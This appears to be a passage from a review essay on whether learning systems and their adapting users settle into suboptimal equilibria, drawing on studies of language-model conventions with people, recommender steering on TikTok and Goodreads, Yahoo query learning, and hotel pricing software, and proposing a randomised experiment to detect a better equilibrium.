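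By contrast, *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* describes a robot and user that seem to have settled. The robot assists wrist movements while estimating the user's cost function, and the user adapts to the assistance. In one experiment, 20 people alternated between two-minute trials with the robot's help and one-minute trials without it. For a representative participant, the robot's estimates stopped changing after about 20 seconds. The researchers call this an *apparent* Nash equilibrium. Stable estimates alone do not show that the pair reached an equilibrium, or whether a better one existed.

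### People and language models describing pictures

In experiments where both sides share a goal, the main difficulty is agreeing on what words mean. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of two people, two copies of the language model GPT-5, and a person with GPT-5. One player described an abstract figure made of geometric shapes, and the other tried to pick it out of a grid of ten. Both then saw whether the choice was right and swapped roles. Each figure came up five times over 50 rounds.

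| | Two people | Two copies of GPT-5 | Person and GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first ten rounds | 81% | 56% | 54% |
| Accuracy, last ten rounds | 93% | 99% | About 70% |
| Words per description, last ten rounds | 6 | 56 | About 30 |

Pairs of people soon developed short names based on what a figure resembled, such as "the ice skater". Two copies of GPT-5 also developed consistent descriptions, but these remained long and relied more on geometry. In mixed pairs, the person often proposed a short name that GPT-5 did not adopt.

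A shared goal was therefore not enough for the mixed pairs to do well, even though people and GPT-5 could each succeed with their own kind. The Overcooked agents had the same difficulty with partners from other training runs.

However, the mixed pairs were probably not at a Nash equilibrium, because their accuracy was still rising and each figure came up only five times. GPT-5 also failed to make good use of feedback from people. It was significantly more likely to reuse its wording after a success than after a failure when describing a figure to another copy of itself, but not when describing one to a person. The experiment did not retrain GPT-5, so it could adapt only to the conversation so far.

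In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use comparisons, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. Its descriptions became about as long as people's, and it reused successful wording more often. Mixed pairs became slightly more accurate but still did much worse than pairs of people. The researchers conclude that style is not the only problem and that people and the model may interpret the figures differently.

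Two copies of a model do not always form conventions so easily. Jones and colleagues cite a similar experiment with pictures of baskets, in which one player gave all the descriptions. Neither mixed pairs nor pairs of models formed conventions, and the models' accuracy fell over time.

### Learning a new language together

Mixed pairs had more success when both sides began with the same invented vocabulary. Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Shared Languages*, used 27 pictures that varied in the shape, colour and number of objects. Participants first learned made-up words for 15 of them. They then took turns naming a picture for their partner, who had to choose it from four, and they could change the words as they played. Fifteen pairs consisted of two people, and another 15 people each played with the language model Llama 3 70B. The researchers told everyone that their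 partner was human.

Pairs of people improved from 52% success in the first of four rounds to 80% in the last. Pairs of a person and a model reached about 66%, well above the 25% expected from guessing, and were still improving when the experiment ended. The words they were using by the end resembled those of pairs of people more than those of pairs of models, so the model seems to have adapted more than the people did.

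The different result may be due to how each model received the pictures. GPT-5 had to interpret ambiguous figures, whereas Llama received the shape, colour and number as text. Both sides in the Llama experiment therefore divided up the pictures in the same way, and only the words could change.

The pairs of models were closer to being stuck. They agreed on words in the first round and then stopped improving. When the researchers later asked for names for all 27 pictures, only 62% of the models' labels were unique, compared with 84% for people. The models were using the same word for several pictures, which is called pooling. Giving every picture its own word would have removed the ambiguity, and pairs with more distinct words did somewhat better.

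One possible reason is that the model always produced the word it considered most likely, so it did not deliberately explore. The task also put little pressure on the models to give different pictures different names, since a shared name causes confusion only when both pictures appear among the four choices. Kouwenhoven and colleagues did not test whether either model could have done better by changing only its own words, so it is unclear whether the pairs had reached a Nash equilibrium.

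### Combining what each side can see

*Co-Creative Learning via Metropolis-Hastings Interaction between Humans and AI* (Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2025) compares the joint results of people and a learning program with a calculated benchmark. A person and the program sorted ten notched circles into up to three categories. The person could see each circle's brightness, size and notch angle, while the program received its brightness and colour. Neither had enough information to sort the circles accurately alone.

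They took turns proposing the name A, B or C for a circle, and the other side accepted or rejected it. The researchers compared three versions of the program:

- One accepted a name according to how well it fitted the program's own category for the circle. For example, if that category was half as likely under the proposed name as under the current one, the program accepted the new name half the time.
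- One accepted every name the person proposed.
- One rejected every name.

The score measured agreement with the names that a statistical model would assign if it had both sides' information, with 1 meaning complete agreement. After 200 proposals, the selective program scored 0.77, the one that always accepted scored 0.72, and the one that always rejected scored 0.47. The first two scored much higher than the third, so the person's proposals gave the program useful information. The first two did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment does not show that selective acceptance is better than always accepting.

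Pairs with scores below 1 were not necessarily stuck. The researchers calculated the scores from the last five rounds, which are too few to estimate very precisely how often each side uses each name, and they did not test whether play had settled. They also excluded 21 of the 90 participants for inactivity or for not following instructions, including people who never changed a category or name. This is reasonable if those people were not paying attention, but it could remove some who would not adapt to a system in ordinary use.

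The people who remained changed less than the program. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the accuracy of their own categories rose from 0.44 to 0.49 with the selective program, while the accuracy of the program's names rose from 0.06 to 0.61.

People can also change their minds while teaching a system. *Exploratory Training* (Shrestha et al., 2023) examines annotators who revise their labels as they learn about the data. An early label may contradict a later one for a similar example, and a system that gives both equal weight will learn partly from judgements the annotator has abandoned.

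### Listeners who anticipate the algorithm

The theory of strategic users predicts that people will sometimes respond to a recommendation in a way meant to influence later ones. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* with 750 people and a music player built for the study.

Participants first listened as they normally would on a service such as Spotify. In a second session, the researchers gave each participant one of three descriptions of how the algorithm learned people's tastes. They had also told half that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and the other half only that the study would use their behaviour to learn about musical preferences. The descriptions did not affect which songs the music player chose, so differences in behaviour could not come from differences in the music.

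Participants told that the algorithm mainly used likes and dislikes clicked those buttons 1.9 times as often as those told that it mainly used listening time. Promising participants recommendations also changed almost every measure of behaviour. Those who were promised recommendations and those who were not received the same descriptions of the algorithm, so this comparison helps rule out the possibility that people were only doing what they thought the researchers wanted. The effects extended beyond the most active listeners, and older participants adapted too.

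The experiment shows that the same person can give a system different feedback on the same songs, depending on what they believe it will do with the feedback. This supports the assumption behind the film example, in which a user ignores comedies they like. But the music player did not adapt to participants during the sessions, so only the participants were learning. Cen and colleagues measured how people changed their behaviour, but not whether the changes would have improved their recommendations or where listeners and a learning algorithm would eventually settle.

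## Evidence from systems in use

A system and its users can reach a suboptimal equilibrium only if users adapt to the system, the system learns from their adapted behaviour, and the two settle on a worse outcome than they could have reached. Good field evidence shows that users adapt. The evidence about what systems learn as a result is thinner, and none of the studies below establishes that a real system and its users are in such an equilibrium.

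### Search users who change their queries

McCamish and colleagues looked for signs of learning in a log of Yahoo searches from July 2010. The log records each query, the ten results and the user's clicks, but not what the user wanted. They therefore defined the intent behind a query as the set of results marked relevant to it in a separate list of ratings. They treated two queries with the same relevant results as two ways of expressing one intent.

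They compared six models of learning on three samples of the log. In win-keep/lose-randomise, users keep a query that has worked. Another model uses only the latest reward from each query. The Bush–Mosteller and Cross models make a query more likely each time it succeeds. The last two are Roth–Erev learning and a version of it that gradually discounts old rewards. Each model processed the first 90% of a sample in order and then predicted the queries in the remaining 10%.

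| Length of sample | Interactions | Users | Interactions per user | Intents | Most accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 8 hours | 622 | 272 | 2.3 | 62 | Win-keep/lose-randomise |
| About 43 hours | 12,323 | 4,056 | 3.0 | 151 | Roth–Erev |
| About 101 hours | 195,468 | 79,516 | 2.5 | 4,829 | Roth–Erev |

In the longer samples, the best-fitting rate of forgetting was close to zero, so the version with forgetting did as well as ordinary Roth–Erev learning. McCamish and colleagues conclude that users follow a simple rule at first and draw on a long memory later.

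This explanation is doubtful because people in the longer samples made hardly more searches each than people in the shortest one, so the typical user had no long history to draw on. The researchers fitted a single strategy to the whole population in each sample. They report that users follow Roth–Erev learning after about 10,000 interactions, but that is the combined number of searches by thousands of people.

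Roth–Erev learning could also fit best in this comparison if nobody was learning. Suppose 70% of searches for a weather forecast use the query "weather" and 30% use "forecast", in random order and always with good results. The Roth–Erev probabilities approach 70% and 30%, while win-keep/lose-randomise always predicts the previous query. Its average squared error is 0.42, compared with 0.21 for Roth–Erev learning. None of the six models represents a population with fixed habits, so this explanation can't be ruled out from the study.

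The log can't show how common adaptation is either, because McCamish and colleagues wanted to study users who learn and kept only the interactions of people who had typed at least two different queries for the same intent. A stronger test would follow individuals for months and check whether their later queries differ from what fixed habits would predict. These doubts about how users learn also apply to the simulation built on this log.

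### People who steer their recommendations

Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023) surveyed 100 TikTok users in the United States between December 2022 and January 2023 for *Recommending to Strategic Users*. Nearly 60% said they did something to shape their feed. About 21% made sure to watch the kinds of video they wanted more of, and 17% used explicit signals such as likes and follows. Some watched videos they did not enjoy so that TikTok would keep showing them that type.

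About 30% of respondents said they would behave differently if TikTok had a private mode that did not record what they watched. Some would watch videos they now avoid because they don't want similar ones to fill their feed, and others would explore new subjects. TikTok's records probably understate these people's interest in such videos and subjects.

*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2025) reports a May 2025 survey of 100 people in the United States about social media, streaming and music services. The survey also covered whether people try to influence what others see.

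| Number of participants who | Their own recommendations | Other people's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Believed their behaviour had an effect on | 92 | 57 |
| Had deliberately interacted with content to influence | 68 | 20 |
| Had deliberately avoided content to influence | 62 | 20 |

Thirty-two people had tried to influence others' feeds in at least one of these ways. Most who interacted with content for this purpose wanted to promote creators or causes they supported. Those who avoided content often wanted to stop something harmful from spreading.

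Both samples are small and consist of people who take paid surveys online. Haupt and colleagues note that theirs was older than TikTok's users overall. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* also asked whether people had ever acted this way, so its figures do not show how much of their behaviour is strategic. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) holds that users will mostly choose the option they like best. This is compatible with the surveys, because someone who skips a video once a week to steer the feed may choose by taste the rest of the time. People can also misreport what they do, although Cen and colleagues found in their music-player experiment that people do change their behaviour.

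In their paper on strategic users, Cen and colleagues write that TikTok users changed how they scrolled after learning that scrolling affected their feed, citing Siles and colleagues (2022), Simpson and colleagues (2022), and Kim and Lim (2023). They also write that Uber drivers changed which rides they accepted and cancelled, citing a February 2020 *WIRED* article by Aarian Marshall. According to its headline, the drivers were adjusting to new rules. The Uber example shows users adapting, but a company that rewrites its rules does not necessarily have a system that learns from its users.

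Steering can leave users worse off even if the platform shares their interests. In Haupt and colleagues' model, people with minority tastes may skip popular videos they would enjoy, to avoid being mistaken for the majority. If the whole minority does this, the platform comes to treat anyone who watches popular videos as part of the majority. Each member would do at least as well if the others stopped, but one person stopping alone does not change what the platform expects. The survey responses fit this account but do not show whether TikTok and its users are in such an equilibrium.

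### What systems learn from adapted behaviour

Users' belief that a platform learns from them is weak evidence of what it learns, and outside researchers can seldom inspect the algorithm. Fedorova and colleagues instead trained their own recommender on reading records from the book site Goodreads. They were interested in TikTok campaigns in which readers deliberately engage with books by marginalised authors.

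They first trained a language model on the original records to suggest young-adult books published in 2015. It mainly recommended popular books, even to readers who preferred niche ones. They then altered the records of 80% of the readers who mostly liked the 30 most popular books. To each of these readers' shelves, they added one of ten niche books and older books by one, three or seven of the niche authors. Models trained on the altered records made much better recommendations to the niche readers, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

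The experiment shows that a recommender can learn from coordinated behaviour, and that the original recommendations could have been better for some readers without being much worse for the rest. However, the researchers simulated the coordination, and real campaigns may never involve such a large share of readers. The researchers also did not let readers respond to the new recommendations.

Their theory explains why the original outcome could last. A platform that explores too little learns about the majority's tastes and recommends popular items to everyone. If enough majority users engage with a niche item, the platform learns who really wants it, and recommendations improve for some users without getting worse for anyone. The platform gains too, whether it aims for accuracy or engagement. But one user acting alone would have almost no effect.

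### Hotel managers and pricing software

The field study that comes closest to measuring a poor outcome is *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2023), which examined pricing at nine hotels over about 14 months. A revenue-management company's software recommended a price for each room and arrival date, and the hotel manager decided whether to change the current price. The data include nearly six million daily observations and about 60,000 bookings.

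The software changed its recommendations about once a week, while managers changed prices about once a month. The main analysis covers cases where the previous price had matched the recommendation. In 84% of price changes, the manager copied the new recommendation exactly. When managers set a price themselves, it moved by only about 0.73% for each 1% change in the recommendation.

Garcia and colleagues argue that managers discount the recommendations because they expect them to be exaggerated. The managers and the company both want the hotel to earn more, and the company advertises its clients' revenue gains. But only the manager spends time on a price change, so the company would like managers to act more often than they choose to. Exaggeration makes a price change seem more urgent. This differs from the cheap-talk model described earlier, in which a biased adviser always wants a higher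 action than the user does.

The researchers estimate that the software exaggerates price changes by a factor of about 1.2, with estimates for individual hotels ranging from about 1.1 to 1.7. If the software's information implies a 10% increase, for example, it recommends 12%. A manager who copies this recommendation raises the price too much, while one who ignores it keeps an outdated price.

They also estimate how the hotels would do if the software set prices automatically. Compared with never changing prices, the current arrangement avoids only about 1% to 3% of the losses from mispricing. Automatic pricing would avoid 4% to 36%, depending on the hotel, even though the software lacks much of what the managers know. On these estimates, both the company and the hotels would gain from automatic pricing, so the current outcome is suboptimal.

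However, strategic exaggeration accounts for little of the loss. Garcia and colleagues attribute about 80% of the gain from automatic pricing to more frequent price changes and only about 10% to removing the exaggeration. The main problem is that managers have little time. Automatic pricing would also take pricing decisions away from them, so it changes the game rather than moving the players to a better equilibrium in the same game.

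The estimates also assume that the two sides are in equilibrium, meaning that managers judge the average exaggeration correctly and the company cannot gain by changing it. When the researchers dropped the second condition, they found somewhat less exaggeration but a similar pattern across hotels. They could not inspect the algorithm or observe the ideal prices. They report that several other models fit the data worse, but managers might also respond only partly to honest advice because they are wary of any large change.

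The software uses booking data, which depend on the prices managers set, but the study does not trace this feedback. Garcia and colleagues excluded cases where the previous price had differed from the recommendation, to keep past prices from affecting the recommendations they analysed. This makes the managers' responses easier to interpret, but it removes much of the process by which managers and software might influence each other.

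### Why a poor equilibrium is hard to recognise

A log records only what people did and how the system replied. In the 4.1 equilibrium, the user never types q2 for e2 and the system never answers q2 with s2, so the log would not show that making both changes raises the total to 5.

Cen and colleagues prove that if users do not act strategically, a platform with a detailed enough set of user types can use past data to predict a new algorithm's performance to any desired accuracy. This guarantee fails if users choose their behaviour to suit the current algorithm. The surveys therefore give a reason to distrust predictions from past data on the very platforms where a poor equilibrium might exist.

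Cause and effect are also hard to separate when both the system and its users are changing. If a query starts to succeed more often, the system may have learned what it means, or users may have stopped typing it for needs the system handles badly. If people type detailed queries less often, that may be why the system answers them poorly, or it may be a response to the poor answers. The Yahoo study modelled only the users, so it cannot distinguish these possibilities.

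Behaviour can stop changing without having reached an equilibrium. People may type a familiar query out of habit when another would work better even if nothing else changed. The hotel managers often kept the same price for weeks while the recommendations changed, because reconsidering it took effort. A platform can also appear stable because dissatisfied users have left.

### An experiment that could find one

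A company could test for a better equilibrium by randomly assigning groups of users to a period of extra exploration. *Algorithmic Collusion or Competition* (2023) uses data from a partial precedent, a field experiment in which Expedia showed some customers its standard hotel ranking and others a random one. Randomizing the ranking separates the effect of a hotel's position from the effect of the qualities that normally determine that position.

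Randomising individual customers is not enough to study how a system and its users adapt together. If one system learns from everybody, what it discovers with the exploring users also changes its answers to the others. Each group would need its own copy of the system and little contact with other groups, as might be possible with separate regions or workplaces. The experiment would have three stages:

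1. All groups use the same low level of exploration until behaviour stops changing, and the company measures the payoffs of both sides.
2. In randomly chosen groups, the system explores more. It concentrates on a few queries at a time, for long enough that users can notice and respond.
3. Exploration returns to its original level, but the system keeps what it has learned. The company measures the payoffs again once behaviour has settled.

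If the exploring groups improve and then fall back, the better outcome depended on the exploration. This would happen in the exploit/serve game, where users share their data only while the system often serves them. If the improvement persists for both sides, the groups may have moved to a better equilibrium.

A simpler possible explanation for a lasting improvement is that the system had been giving poor answers and could have improved without users changing. The company could check this by briefly pairing users from the exploring groups with the old system, and users from the other groups with the new one. The table shows the totals this test would produce if the groups had moved from the 4.1 equilibrium to the better arrangement.

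| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Users with old habits | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| Users with new habits | 4.0 | 5.0 |

Changing only the system or only the users' habits lowers the total, but changing both raises it. If the only problem were that the old system gave poor answers, the new system would do better even with users who kept their old habits. In the university example, where the poor equilibrium is not strict, either change alone would leave the payoff at 1/3, and both together would raise it to 2/3. Each swap must end before either side adapts to the other. The swaps also test only one alternative for each side, so the company would need to try others before concluding that neither side could gain by changing alone.

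In the last stage, the company could still be misled if users kept their new behaviour out of habit for a while after it had stopped being worthwhile. Observing people who join after the exploration has ended would help to check for this. If they learn the same behaviour, old habits alone cannot explain why it lasts.

The experiment would need many groups, because each group's system and users settle together and so count as one observation. Suppose average success rates vary between groups with a standard deviation of five percentage points. With 20 groups in each condition, the 95% margin of error for the difference is about three points. With only two groups, researchers could not tell whether exploration caused the difference or the groups had settled differently by chance, even if there were a million users.

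Clicks would be a poor measure of users' payoff, because some people click on content they do not enjoy in order to steer the system. The company would also have to ask users how satisfied they were, or check whether they had done what they set out to do.

If exploration didn't improve the outcome, a better one might still exist, because the system might have explored the wrong queries or stopped before users responded. A lasting loss would be more informative, because it would suggest that exploration had moved the groups from a better equilibrium to a worse one, as it can in the stag hunt.
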